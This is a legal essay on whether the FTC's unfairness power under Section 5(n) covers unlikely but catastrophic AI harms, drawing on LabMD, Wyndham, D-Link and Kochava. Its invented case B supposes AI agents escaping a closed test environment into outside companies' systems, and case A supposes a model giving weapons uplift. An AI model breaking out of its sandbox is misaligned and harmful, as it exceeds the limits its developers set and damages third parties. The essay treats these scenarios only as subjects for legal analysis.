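# Can the FTC's Power over Unfair Practices Reach Unlikely but Catastrophic Harms from AI?

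## The unfairness test and three AI harms to try it on

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency responsible for both competition and consumer protection. Most of its consumer work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." The section, found in the U.S. Code under *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, exempts banks, credit unions, common carriers, airlines and, for some purposes, meatpackers, but not AI developers.

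The FTC's 1980s case against Orkin, a pest-control firm, is a typical unfairness case. Orkin had sold lifetime termite protection at a fixed annual fee and then raised the fee on 207,000 contracts. According to a history of the doctrine by J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, the increase cost each customer about seven dollars a year and brought the company more than $7.5 million. The injury was certain, small for each person, and limited to people who had bought the product. By contrast, some of the harms that people now fear from AI will probably not happen in any given year, but they would be enormous if they did, and most of the victims would never have used the product. Whether Section 5 reaches such harms depends mainly on Section 5(n), a 1994 amendment that limits what the agency may call unfair.

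### Unfairness and deception

"Unfair" and "deceptive" are separate grounds, and the FTC can win a case on either. In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Unfairness covers practices that do unjustified harm, even when the company has told the truth.

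Deception and unfairness cases differ in what the FTC has to prove. On Beales's account, deception is a subset of unfairness in which the agency does not have to weigh harm against benefits, because a material falsehood almost never has benefits worth protecting. In other unfairness cases, it does have to weigh them. The Commission distinguished the two in its 1984 decision on International Harvester, whose tractors could spray burning-hot gasoline at a farmer who opened the fuel cap while the engine was hot. It held that the company's silence about this rare but severe danger was unfair though not deceptive.

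Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot that refuses all requests for help with dangerous pathogens, but knows that the refusals often fail. The FTC could bring a deception case without estimating how likely an attack is. But a company can cure a false claim by withdrawing it, and a developer that publishes an accurate account of its weak safeguards has deceived nobody. Most of the people an attack would kill would never have read the advertisement. Deception law can therefore punish lies about catastrophic risk but does much less to reduce the risk itself. If reducing that risk is the FTC's job at all, the agency must rely on its power over unfair practices.

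### The wording of Section 5(n)

In Section 5(n), Congress denied the Commission authority to declare a practice unfair unless certain conditions hold. Textbooks usually describe a "three-part test", but the provision contains five conditions when each is counted separately. It ends with a rule about evidence.

1. The practice "causes or is likely to cause" the injury. The agency need not wait for harm to occur, but how probable the harm must be is a matter of dispute.
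2. The injury is "substantial."
3. The injury is "to consumers." Section 5 contains no definition of the word.
4. The injury is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves."
5. The injury is "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition."
6. The Commission "may consider established public policies as evidence," but those policies "may not serve as a primary basis" for its finding.

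A practice is legally unfair only if it meets all of the first five. The sixth matters for AI because public policy is very clearly against, for example, biological weapons. The FTC may cite that policy to show how serious an injury would be, but it must still prove injury and may not rest its case mainly on the policy.

The statute leaves unclear whether a practice that meets all the conditions is automatically unfair. The phrase "no authority … unless" makes the conditions necessary but leaves room for further requirements. But Congress put the provision under the heading "Definition of unfair acts or practices" in the *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994*, which suggests that the conditions are the whole test. Either way, the agency has discretion, because before it issues a complaint it must also conclude that a proceeding would be in the public interest.

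Section 5 could cover an American developer whose model contributes to a disaster overseas. It extends to practices in foreign commerce if they involve material conduct within the United States or are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury there. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, however, this extension lapses on September 30, 2027 unless Congress renews it.

### From the cigarette rule to the 1994 amendment

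In 1914 Congress chose not to list unfair practices. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Sperry & Hutchinson Co* (1972), quoted the Senate committee's reason, which was that if Congress wrote twenty practices into the law, "it would be quite possible to invent others." Because of that choice, the 1914 statute can apply to AI. The original ban covered only unfair methods of competition. In 1938 Congress added unfair or deceptive acts or practices, which let the agency protect consumers directly.

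For a quarter of a century, the Commission made little effort to say what "unfair" meant on its own. Then, in justifying a 1964 rule on cigarette advertising, it said it would ask whether a practice offended established public policy, whether it was immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses.

These criteria became famous through a case that the FTC lost against Sperry & Hutchinson, a company that sold trading stamps. Shops gave the stamps to customers as a bonus, and customers pasted them into books and exchanged them for goods. The company went to court to shut down independent exchanges where people swapped or sold stamps, and the FTC ordered it to stop. The Supreme Court refused to sustain the order because the Commission's opinion had relied only on harm to competition, a theory the agency did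 not defend on appeal. But the justices also held that Section 5 protects consumers whether or not a practice harms competition. They said the Commission could look to public values beyond the antitrust laws, "like a court of equity," and in a footnote they set out the three criteria from 1964 without criticism.

How the agency used this encouragement is disputed. According to Beales, the Commission treated any one of the criteria as sufficient and began to base policy on its members' personal values. The low point was an attempt to ban all advertising directed at children as "immoral, unscrupulous, and unethical." The Commission's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, suggested that it might also use unfairness against tax cheats and polluters. The *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny." Congress withheld the agency's funding and closed it for several days, restricted its power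 to make rules on advertising, and did not reauthorize it for fourteen years.

Luke Herrine tells the story differently in *The Folklore of Unfairness*. By 1977 the FTC had at least seventeen consumer rulemakings under way, and unfairness played a growing but not dominant part in them. Members of Congress held repeated hearings to ask why the agency was not moving faster. Herrine argues that the children's advertising proposal was new but no great departure from earlier work, and that it was the politics that changed. A newly organized business lobby turned on the agency, and the economists and lawyers who came in with President Reagan wanted unfairness defined only by economic costs and benefits to consumers.

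Neither account fits the dates neatly. Congress did push the agency forward and then punish it within a few years, as Herrine's account implies. But the agency began retreating to a test based on injury before Reagan took office, and Pertschuk himself signed the statement that set out the test. The disagreement still matters for AI. A judge who shares Beales's view of the 1970s will be wary of an agency that turns a broad public fear into a consumer protection case, and Beales holds that "essentially political choices" about which policies to pursue belong elsewhere. Herrine holds that the agency was meant to adapt its standards to whatever new practices businesses came up with.

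The FTC retreated in a letter to Senators Wendell Ford and John Danforth, who had asked what it understood by unfairness. The letter, known as the Policy Statement of December 1980 (FTC 1980), made unjustified consumer injury the main question. The injury had to be substantial, not reasonably avoidable by consumers, and not outweighed by offsetting benefits. The Commission dropped unethical conduct as a separate ground, noting that it had never relied on that ground alone. It kept public policy mostly as evidence, but reserved the right to act on a policy so clear that it settled the question of injury. In 1982 the Commission gave up that right too, in a letter to two other senators that recommended a statutory definition.

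Congress took twelve more years to enact one. The U.S. Senate passed its *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1993* with the injury test in the same words that are now law. The Senate's version lacked the sentences on public policy and would have barred new advertising rules based on unfairness. Negotiations with the House added those sentences and removed the ban. Although the 1994 amendment narrowed the agency's discretion, the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet noted in *FTC reauthorization* that the deal let the agency regulate unfair advertising for the first time since 1980.

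### What Congress left out

Section 5(n) codifies the core of the Policy Statement's test. Several other parts of the Statement have no counterpart in the statute, and some of them bear directly on unlikely disasters.

| Point | 1980 Policy Statement | Section 5(n) |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial, unavoidable, not outweighed by benefits | Required | Required |
| Harm that has not yet happened | "Significant risk of concrete harm" may suffice | Practice must be "likely to cause" injury |
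| Small harm to very many people | May suffice | No mention |
| Trivial or speculative harm | Excluded | No mention |
| Emotional and other subjective harm | Ordinarily excluded | No mention |
| Costs of a remedy, including lost innovation | Part of the weighing | No mention |
| Public policy | Evidence, and occasionally enough alone | Evidence, never the primary basis |

The most important omission is footnote 12. It qualifies a sentence in which the FTC said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms." Under the footnote, an injury may be substantial enough if it does "a small harm to a large number of people," as with Orkin's seven dollars, or if it raises "a significant risk of concrete harm."

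In ordinary speech, a risk can be "significant" even if the harm is not "likely." A surgeon would call a 1 in 100 chance of death a significant risk but would never tell the patient that death was likely. People judge whether a risk is significant partly by how bad the outcome would be, while "likely" usually refers to probability alone. Whether a very improbable but very large harm meets the standard therefore depends almost entirely on which of the two phrases governs.

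Neither the Senate's 1993 bill nor the final act contains the footnote's words. One reading is that Congress adopted the Commission's explanation of "substantial injury" along with its test. On that reading, exposure to a significant risk is already an injury, and a company that creates the risk "causes" that injury today. Another reading is that Congress, which had the Statement in front of it, chose to cover future harm with the words "likely to cause" and leave out the looser phrase. The wording gives this second reading some support, since Congress would have had little need to add "or is likely to cause" if every significant risk already counted as an injury. Even on the second reading, the agency can use the footnote to explain what "substantial" means once a court has accepted that the harm is likely.

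The Statement's examples of risk also support both sides. To show that unwarranted dangers to health and safety can be unfair, the Commission cited a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had given away sample razor blades in a way that put them within reach of small children. The example does not depend on any child having been hurt, and the children had bought nothing. But the Commission added that it might not be the right body to act where another agency had primary jurisdiction over a safety matter. It also recalled turning down a petition for a rule on the disclosure of aerosol propellants, because scientific and legislative bodies with better expertise were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons. A developer's lawyers would certainly mention that petition, since it is perhaps the closest thing in the Statement to a large, diffuse, technically uncertain danger.

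### How the agency can act

The FTC's overview describes four ways the agency can act. It can investigate, usually with a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony. The demand comes before any lawsuit and implies no finding of guilt. It can issue an administrative complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and try the case before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the Commission itself and then to a federal court of appeals. It can ask a federal district court for an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. And it can make a rule that defines a practice as unfair for everyone, if it has reason to believe the practice is "prevalent."

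The FTC can open an investigation without proving any of the elements in Section 5(n). The other three routes depend on those elements, because Congress applied the test to rules as well as to individual cases, and an injunction against an unfair practice depends on the practice being unfair. Rulemaking also requires the practice to be prevalent, which the FTC may struggle to show if it is worried about a single reckless release, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models.

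### Three invented cases

Lawyers have already applied the unfairness test to discrimination by AI, which is an easier case. *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, by Andrew Selbst and a co-author, argues that discriminatory AI will usually meet the test, and cites an August 2022 FTC notice that raised the possibility of rules on algorithmic discrimination. When a biased system denies someone a loan, that person suffers a concrete loss, and such losses happen every day. The test is harder to apply to harms that are rare, vast, or spread so thinly that nobody can identify the victim.

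The three cases below and their numbers are invented. In each, the company has told the truth about its product, so the FTC cannot allege deception and must rely on its power over unfair practices.

In case A, a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards (measures that lower the chance of misuse or loss of control, such as refusals, access limits and monitoring). The model provides weapons uplift, meaning it makes some users materially more able to build or use a weapon of mass harm. The release creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people and would not otherwise have happened. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent. If a product killed ten strangers every year, no one would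 doubt that the injury was substantial. Case A has the same expected harm, but there is about a 99 percent chance that nobody dies in a given decade.

In case B, a developer is testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, inside a closed computing environment. The agents leave it and enter the systems of outside companies that have no dealings with the developer. This is an example of loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond the limits its developer set and the developer cannot reliably stop it. The companies spend some money on repairs and suffer no lasting damage. People fear that the same thing could happen on a far larger scale and shut down hospitals or power grids. Unlike in case A, nobody knows how likely that disaster is. The FTC could prove the modest injury that has already happened but could only infer the disaster, and it would need to decide how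 much of its case to base on each.

Cases A and B both threaten catastrophic harm, meaning mass death or comparable damage from a single event or a connected series of events. In case C, the harm is not catastrophic, but it is almost certain and already under way. A model that a large part of the public uses makes public debate slightly worse for everyone by making arguments a little more uniform and spreading errors a little further. No one can identify a specific financial loss or an injured person, and the effect on people who never use the product is as great as the effect on its users. Case C is included because it reverses the problem of case A. Its probability is high, but the effect is hard to describe as an injury. Each side could quote the Policy Statement, under which a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The Commission also promised in it to leave alone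 advertisements whose only fault is that some people find them tasteless or contrary to their social views.

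## How probable an injury must be before the FTC can act

Section 5(n) lets the FTC act against a practice that "is likely to cause" substantial injury, but it does not define "likely" or set a percentage or time limit. There are three main ways to read the word.

On the strict reading, an injury is likely only if its probability is above 50 percent. On the middle reading, the probability may be lower, as long as a sensible observer would think the injury might well happen. Nobody has set an exact minimum for this reading, but a chance of 20 or 30 percent would probably be enough, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 would not. The third reading is a sliding scale with no fixed minimum, on which the probability the FTC must show falls as the injury grows. In its simplest form, the FTC must show that the expected harm, *p* × *L*, is substantial, where *p* is the probability of the injury and *L* is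 its size.

The three readings treat Russian roulette differently. With one bullet in six chambers, a single pull of the trigger kills about 17 percent of the time, which makes the game likely to cause death on the middle reading but not on the strict one. If the gun had a thousand chambers, the odds would equal the yearly odds in case A, and only the sliding scale would cover the game. It would do so more easily if the one bullet could kill 10,000 people.

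### The LabMD dispute

The readings came into conflict in a case about LabMD, a medical laboratory that tested samples for doctors and held personal data on more than 750,000 patients. Its billing manager had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on her work computer to download music. According to *Opinion of the Commission* (Ramirez, 2016), the program let any other user copy anything in her documents folder. The folder contained a 1,718-page report with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of about 9,300 patients, including codes for HIV, herpes and prostate cancer tests. In February 2008, an analyst at Tiversa, a data security firm, found and downloaded the report. Tiversa tried to sell LabMD its services and falsely claimed that the file had spread further. When LabMD declined, Tiversa reported the company to the FTC, which issued a complaint in August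 2013.

The FTC's staff could not name a victim. Apart from Tiversa, the only outsiders known to have received the file were a university researcher and the FTC itself. LabMD had never told the patients about the leak, so they had little reason to come forward.

In November 2015 the FTC's chief administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, dismissed the complaint because, according to the FTC's notice of the decision, the staff had not proved that LabMD's conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. He made no findings on whether LabMD's security was reasonable, whether patients could have avoided the harm, or whether any benefits outweighed it. *FTC v LabMD ruling issued FTC loses data security enforcement case* (2015), on the news site DataBreaches.net, reproduces his closing passage, in which he wrote that the staff had shown the "possibility" of harm but no "probability"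 of it, and that "fundamental fairness" required more than "hypothetical or theoretical harm." The staff had argued that victims of identity theft often do not know they are victims. According to *When Do Data Security Breaches Cause Substantial Consumer Harm*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, Chappell answered that this did not explain why the FTC's own investigation had failed to find even one victim.

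The Commission reversed him in July 2016, in an opinion by its chairwoman, Edith Ramirez. It held that the leak had already caused substantial injury, because exposing someone's medical tests harms that person even if no thief uses the information. As a separate ground, it held that the leak was likely to cause further injury, such as identity theft. On this second ground Ramirez adopted the sliding scale. She wrote that a large enough potential injury can make a practice unfair even when that injury will probably never happen.

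She also rejected Chappell's reliance on the absence of victims. She held that the FTC must judge how likely harm was when the company acted, not by what happened afterwards. This principle would matter a great deal in case A, because a decade would probably pass without an attack even if the estimated risk were exactly right. Ten years without an attack would therefore be almost no evidence in the developer's favor.

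But the Commission did not need the sliding scale to decide the case, because it found that the chance of harm was high. It relied on Clay Shields, a computer scientist who testified for the staff. Shields accepted that any one user of the network was unlikely to download the file. But between two and five million people were online at any time, and he said that over weeks or months even a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 would lead to many downloads. If two million people each have an independent chance of 1 in 1,000,000, the chance that at least one of them downloads the file is about 86 percent. With five million people, it is above 99 percent.

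The staff had also argued that LabMD's poor security was unfair even without the LimeWire leak, because it put all 750,000 patients at risk. Ramirez wrote that there was no need to address this argument. So even at its most ambitious, the Commission tied its finding to an incident, and it left undecided the part of the case most like case A, where a company has weak safeguards and nothing has yet gone wrong.

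LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and asked it to suspend the order during the appeal. The company had closed by then and had less than $5,000 in cash, while postage alone for notifying patients would cost more than $4,000. Three judges suspended the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016). They agreed that the FTC could reasonably refuse to read "likely" as "high probability." But they thought that "probable" and "reasonably expected," the definitions in the dictionaries the FTC had cited, both set a higher threshold than the FTC's. They wrote that they "do not read the word 'likely' to include something that has a low likelihood" and did not believe that such a reading was reasonable.

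A stay settles only whether an order takes effect during the appeal. A party can get one without showing that it is right, by raising a serious legal question, if a stay would do little harm to others and denying it would do the party irreparable harm. The judges held that LabMD had "(at least)" raised such a question. Elsewhere they wrote more cautiously that the FTC's interpretation "may not be reasonable." Their view did not bind the judges who later decided the appeal, and it does not bind courts elsewhere in the country. The final judgment in 2018 went against the FTC because of how the agency had worded its order, and left the meaning of "likely" undecided.

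Still, the stay is worse for the sliding scale than its preliminary status suggests. The judges doubted the FTC's reading even though they assumed they had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency. Courts no longer owe the agency that deference, so the FTC would now have to persuade a judge that the sliding scale is the best reading of the statute.

### Arguments for the strict reading

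In his argument from the text, Chappell took Merriam-Webster's main definition of "likely," "having a high probability of occurring or being true," and concluded that the injury must be probable. Ramirez objected that he had relied on one dictionary when others differ. Ordinary usage supports Chappell to some extent, since few people would say that rain is likely when the forecast gives it a 30 percent chance. So does the structure of the provision, which denies the FTC authority unless a practice "causes" injury or is "likely to cause" it. A judge who sees the provision as a limit will want "likely to cause" to mean something fairly close to actually causing injury.

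Section 5's provision on foreign commerce also suggests that "likely" means more than foreseeable. It covers practices that are "likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury" in the United States, and the words "reasonably foreseeable" would add nothing if "likely" meant only foreseeable. But Congress wrote that provision in 2006, so it is weak evidence of what a different Congress meant by "likely" in 1994.

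The first part of Chappell's historical argument was that Congress had "considered, but rejected" footnote 12's "significant risk of concrete harm" by leaving it out of the statute. Ramirez replied that the legislative history contains no evidence of a rejection. The Senate committee's report said that the amendment was meant to codify the Statement's principles. A stronger reply is that Chappell's reasoning would also mean Congress rejected the other half of the footnote, on small harms to large numbers of people. Congress left that half out too, but courts have continued to accept it without difficulty.

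Chappell's second point, according to Epstein Becker Green's account of his decision, was that the FTC's past findings of unfairness had all rested on proof of actual harm. The Commission cited its Philip Morris case, which involved razor blades that had not yet hurt any child, but that case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the theory. His point holds if it is limited to contested cases, although a habit of bringing easier cases does not show that the law requires proof of actual harm.

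The policy argument for the strict reading is that it makes the law certain. A company should be able to find out in advance whether its conduct is legal, and an agency that can act on remote possibilities can act against almost anyone. This argument will carry some weight with judges who remember the fight over children's advertising. But a 50 percent threshold makes the law certain only if somebody can measure the probability, and usually nobody can. The threshold also leads to strange results, since the FTC could act against a 55 percent chance that customers will lose a few dollars each but not against a 45 percent chance that a product will kill thousands.

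Some of the appeal of the strict reading may come from confusing the probability that an injury will occur with the probability that a party's claims are true. In an ordinary civil case, a party must prove its claims by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more probably true than not. Berin Szoka, the president of TechFreedom, a think tank that supported LabMD, described Chappell's decision as requiring the staff to prove actual harm or the likelihood of harm "by a preponderance of the evidence." This is the correct standard of proof, but it does not define how probable an injury must be to count as likely. If the statute covered risks of 1 in 1,000, the FTC would have to persuade the judge that the risk was more probably than not at least that high, but not that the injury itself was more probable than not.

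### Arguments for the middle reading

The middle reading has the best support in the dictionaries. Black's Law Dictionary treats an outcome as likely if it is "reasonably expected" or if there is a strong tendency toward it. Collins defines the ordinary adjective as "probable" but gives "tending to or inclined" when an infinitive follows, as it does in Section 5(n). Ramirez used these entries to support a looser reading of the word. The Eleventh Circuit replied that it could not see how "tending to or inclined" differed from "reasonably expected." Even if the court was right, people reasonably expect and prepare for many things that are less than 50 percent likely to happen. A parent who learns that a toy has a 30 percent chance of breaking into sharp pieces would expect trouble from it.

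The historical argument is that Congress adopted the Policy Statement's understanding of injury, including footnote 12. The footnote's word "significant" limits the kind of risk that counts, and the Statement also excluded "merely speculative" harm. A reading that allows action on serious risks but not remote ones gives effect to both phrases.

The staff in the LabMD case read the footnote even more broadly. They argued that a company that creates a significant risk thereby *causes* a substantial injury, so the FTC need not show that further harm is likely. Ramirez did not accept this argument and held that such risks belong under "likely to cause." Her holding weakens the most direct argument for avoiding the "likely" requirement in case A, which is that living under a 1 in 1,000 threat already injures the public.

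As a matter of policy, the middle reading lets the FTC prevent harm without making it regulate every conceivable danger. Ramirez quoted Senator Albert Cummins, a sponsor of the 1914 Act, who said its purpose was "to seize the offender before his ravages have gone to the length necessary" to bring him within existing law. When Cummins spoke, the bill covered only unfair competition, and by existing law he meant antitrust law, so the quotation supports early action in general but gives little guidance on how early the FTC can act.

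But nobody can say where the floor is. A judge asked whether a 10 percent chance is a real prospect may well ask what it is a chance of, since a 10 percent chance of death is much harder to ignore than a 10 percent chance of a headache. Once her answer depends on the size of the injury, she has begun to use a sliding scale. She could still insist that below some probability, perhaps 1 or 5 percent, no injury counts as likely, however large it is. This combination of a scale and a floor may best fit both the statute's wording and the FTC's past practice, but it would not help the agency in case A.

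### Arguments for the sliding scale

The textual argument for the scale is that courts read words in context, and "likely" appears in the phrase "likely to cause substantial injury," so its meaning should depend partly on the size of the injury. Ramirez concluded that Congress "intended to incorporate the concept of risk," a term engineers and insurers use for the combination of probability and magnitude.

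A court can read "likely" and "substantial" together without letting one cancel the other. In Section 5(n), "substantial" already covers the magnitude of the injury. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death is "likely" because the death toll is so high, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of a broken wrist is not, then "likely" no longer describes probability. This is the core of the Eleventh Circuit's objection, and the Commission gave no good answer to it in its opinion. Congress could easily have written "creates an unreasonable risk of substantial injury" instead of using the word "likely."

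The historical argument is somewhat stronger. According to Ramirez, Congress approved of the existing case law in 1994, and that case law included the Commission's decision on International Harvester's tractors. The harmful accidents in that case had happened at "a rate of less than .001 percent," but they included deaths and severe burns. Because the accidents had already happened, the rate described how rare they were among tractors, not the chance that anybody at all would be hurt. The decision therefore shows that the FTC can act when each consumer faces a low probability of harm, but it is much weaker support for acting when probably no one will be injured.

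The scale makes sense as policy. People take more care to avoid a small chance of a large loss than the same chance of a small one, and they do not consider this irrational. Ramirez compared her approach to negligence law, where liability depends on whether conduct creates an unreasonable risk of harm. A rule based only on probability would give the FTC the most power over frequent, modest injuries and the least over the rare ones that do the most damage. Under such a rule, a product that killed ten people every year would be illegal, but the FTC could not act on case A, which has the same average death toll.

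The comparison with negligence is only partly right, however. In a negligence suit, the court weighs probability against magnitude to decide whether the defendant was careless, but the plaintiff normally cannot recover damages unless an injury has happened. The Commission does the same weighing without requiring that an injury has happened. The FTC would reply that its role is to prevent harm, while private suits compensate people for it. Ramirez cited an earlier appeals court decision in which the court referred to Section 5's "prophylactic purpose." This is a fair reply to the charge of misusing negligence law, but it does not establish how much prevention Congress authorized.

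A scale with no minimum probability also has no natural stopping point. If someone claims that a product has a 1 in 1,000,000,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, *p* × *L* is 8 deaths, close to the figure in case A. Yet nobody could distinguish a risk of one in a billion from a risk of one in a trillion, and the expected harm of the second is 0.008 deaths. A large enough claimed harm can therefore make up for almost any lack of probability. The FTC would respond that such a figure is "merely speculative" and that it must have evidence for *p*. But Ramirez also wrote that the analysis does not require "precise quantification," only an overall understanding of the level of risk. That makes the FTC's task easier in court, but a judge without numbers has little way to tell when the agency has acted on too small a probability.

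### Whether the scale counts magnitude twice

Another objection is that the scale gives the size of the injury too much influence. The FTC can first call an improbable injury likely because it is large, and then count its size again when weighing the injury against the benefits of the practice.

Considering an injury's magnitude at both stages does not count it twice. In case A, the FTC first asks whether an expected 10 deaths a year is a substantial injury. It then asks whether the benefits outweigh those same 10 expected deaths, not 20. Likewise, a bank may use an applicant's income to decide both whether to lend and how much, without counting the income twice. The strict reading also considers magnitude at both stages, because it requires the injury to be substantial and then weighs it against the benefits.

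The FTC would truly be double counting if it ignored the probability after the first stage. Having decided that the attack was "likely," it might weigh all 10,000 deaths against the benefits as though the attack were certain, which would overstate the harm a thousandfold. The FTC can avoid this by discounting the injury by its probability at the second stage as well. The Commission's opinion is compatible with this approach but does not state it explicitly. The omission hardly mattered in LabMD's case, because LabMD did not dispute that better security was available at low cost.

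A stronger version of the objection is that the scale makes the first element redundant. If *p* × *L* is greater than the benefits, *B*, then *p* × *L* will nearly always be substantial too, unless the benefits are trivial. Almost every case that passes the weighing will therefore also pass the first test, so the word "likely" will almost never affect the result. Courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that gives a word no effect. A separate requirement of likelihood also has a practical use, since it can stop a case before the agency compares a rough guess about harm with a rough guess about benefits.

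The FTC can answer that the first test still excludes trivial expected harms from practices that have no benefits. This is true, but it is odd to read "likely" as excluding those harms when "substantial" already does. Double counting is therefore a poor argument against the scale, and redundancy is perhaps the strongest one after the plain meaning of "likely".

### What other courts have required

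Ramirez claimed support from a decision of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The case concerned Wyndham, a hotel company that had allowed one hotel's system to use "micros" as both the user name and the password. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took payment card data from more than 619,000 consumers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

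Judge Thomas Ambro (2015) wrote in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* that the Act "expressly contemplates the possibility that conduct can be unfair before actual injury occurs." This follows from the statute's wording and is common to all three readings. He also wrote that the test considers "the probability and expected size" of the harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, along with the cost to them of stronger security.

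Ambro made the second remark while deciding whether the statute had given Wyndham fair notice that its security might be illegal. The remark sounds like the sliding scale, and Ramirez treated it as one, but Ambro was describing the whole test, including the weighing of benefits, where everybody agrees that probability and size both matter. He was not interpreting "likely," and had no need to, because the fraud had already happened. His court also expressly declined to consider whether the FTC had properly pleaded an unfairness claim, because that issue was not part of the appeal. *Wyndham* thus supports early action and the use of expected harm in the weighing, but leaves open how probable an injury must be before the weighing begins.

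In January 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, which makes internet routers and cameras, over security flaws that could let attackers in, though there had been no known incident. Maureen Ohlhausen, a commissioner when the agency decided *LabMD*, voted against the complaint, as WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* notes. In September Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California dismissed the unfairness claim in his *Order re Motion to Dismiss*.

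Donato wrote that the FTC had not identified "a single incident" in which anyone had misused a consumer's data or taken over a camera. Without concrete facts, it was "just as possible" that D-Link Systems' devices "are not likely to substantially harm consumers." Morrison Mahoney's *U.S. District Court Dismisses FTC's D-Link Unfairness Claim in Enforcement Action* points out that the flaws went back to 2011, so an incident could have come to light over several years. The trade publication SC Media reported that Donato gave the FTC until October 20 to amend its complaint.

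Donato faulted the FTC for pleading too few facts. He did not say that a well-documented risk below 50 percent would fail, so his order is narrower than the rejection of risk-based cases it is sometimes taken to be. The sliding scale also requires facts, since *p* × *L* can't be estimated without a basis for *p*. Donato also suggested that the claim might have fared better if the FTC had tied it to its allegations of deception. A customer who pays for a secure router and gets an insecure one has already lost something, even if no one ever attacks it. The FTC could not make that argument in cases A and B, because the developers told the truth.

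The FTC's case against Kochava, a data broker in Idaho, shows how adding facts can save a complaint that has been dismissed. The FTC sued Kochava in 2022 for selling location data from mobile phones, arguing that buyers could use it to follow a person to an abortion clinic, a place of worship or a shelter. In May 2023 Judge B. Lynn Winmill dismissed the complaint but allowed the agency to try again. He accepted that selling the data could be unfair because of what third parties might do with it. But the FTC had alleged only that they could do harm, and he wanted facts showing a "significant risk" that they would. The FTC filed a longer complaint with more detail about what the data revealed and how people had been harmed through similar data. In February 2024 Winmill let the case proceed.

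Winmill used the phrase from footnote 12 as his standard. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Idaho and California, had repeated that phrase in a 2010 case about fraudulent checks. Winmill did not require harm to be more likely than not, but he also did not say that a tiny risk would be enough if the harm were large. His rulings fit the middle reading best, although they decided only whether the FTC's allegations, if true, were enough for the case to proceed.

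The result could therefore depend on which court hears the case. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and if the FTC sued one of them in federal court there, the judge would start from the Ninth Circuit's language, which is more favorable to the FTC. If the FTC used its own administrative process instead, the company could appeal in any circuit where it does business. A developer with customers across the country could choose the Eleventh Circuit, where three judges have written that "likely" excludes a low likelihood.

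### Cases A and B under the three readings

The table gives the result for this element alone. A practice that passes must still meet the rest of the test.

| Reading | Case A: 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an attack that kills 10,000 | Case B: the break-ins that have happened | Case B: the feared shutdown of hospitals or power grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| More probable than not | Fails | Passes | Fails |
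| Real prospect | Fails | Passes | Probably fails |
| Sliding scale | Passes | Passes | Depends on evidence for some probability |

The outcome of case A depends on the choice of reading. Considering a longer period would not satisfy the strict reading, because at a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the model would have to stay in use for 693 years before an attack became more likely than not. The FTC also cannot repeat the argument that worked for Shields. He could turn a tiny chance per user into a high chance overall because millions of users might each have downloaded the file, largely independently of one another. The figure in case A already accounts for every user of the model, and the 10,000 victims would die together or not at all. The International Harvester decision therefore helps the FTC less than it seems to. Each farmer's risk was tiny, but accidents had already happened among the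 company's many tractors, while in case A a decade will probably pass without any attack.

The FTC might do slightly better with a rule that covered the whole industry. If ten developers each released such a model and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 10 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A judge who favored the middle reading might accept that as a real prospect, especially with so many lives at stake. But she would have to agree to judge a rule by the combined risk from everyone it covers. The FTC would also have to show that the practice is prevalent.

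In case B, the choice of reading matters less. The agents have already broken into other companies' systems, and those companies have paid for repairs, so the FTC can rely on "causes" without having to show that injury is "likely". If the developer keeps testing in the same way, another similar break-in may well be more probable than not, in which case even the strict reading of "likely" covers future break-ins too. But these arguments cover only injuries on the scale of modest repair bills.

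The FTC would have more trouble acting against the possible shutdown of hospitals or power grids. On the strict reading, it would have to show that a shutdown is more likely than not. On the middle reading, the earlier break-ins are some evidence of what the agents tend to do, but breaking into a system and spending some of its owner's money is very different from disabling a hospital. The sliding scale looks more promising because the harm would be enormous, but it requires at least a rough probability, which nobody has in case B. The scale would help the FTC most when a danger is improbable but well understood, as in case A, and much less when the danger is new and of unknown probability, which is closer to the position the agency is likely to be in with AI.

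## Which injuries count, and whether the victims must be consumers

Even when an injury is certain, the FTC must still show that it is a kind of harm the statute covers, that it is large enough, and that it falls on "consumers." Lawyers often treat these as one question because Section 5(n) combines them in the phrase "substantial injury to consumers," but a case can fail on any one of them. Disgust is usually the wrong kind of harm, even if an advertisement disgusts ten million viewers. Losing money is the right kind, but a single one-dollar overcharge by a shop is too small. A quarry whose blasting cracks the walls of nearby houses does expensive damage, but a court might hold that the homeowners are not consumers because they never bought any stone.

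### Money, health and less tangible harms

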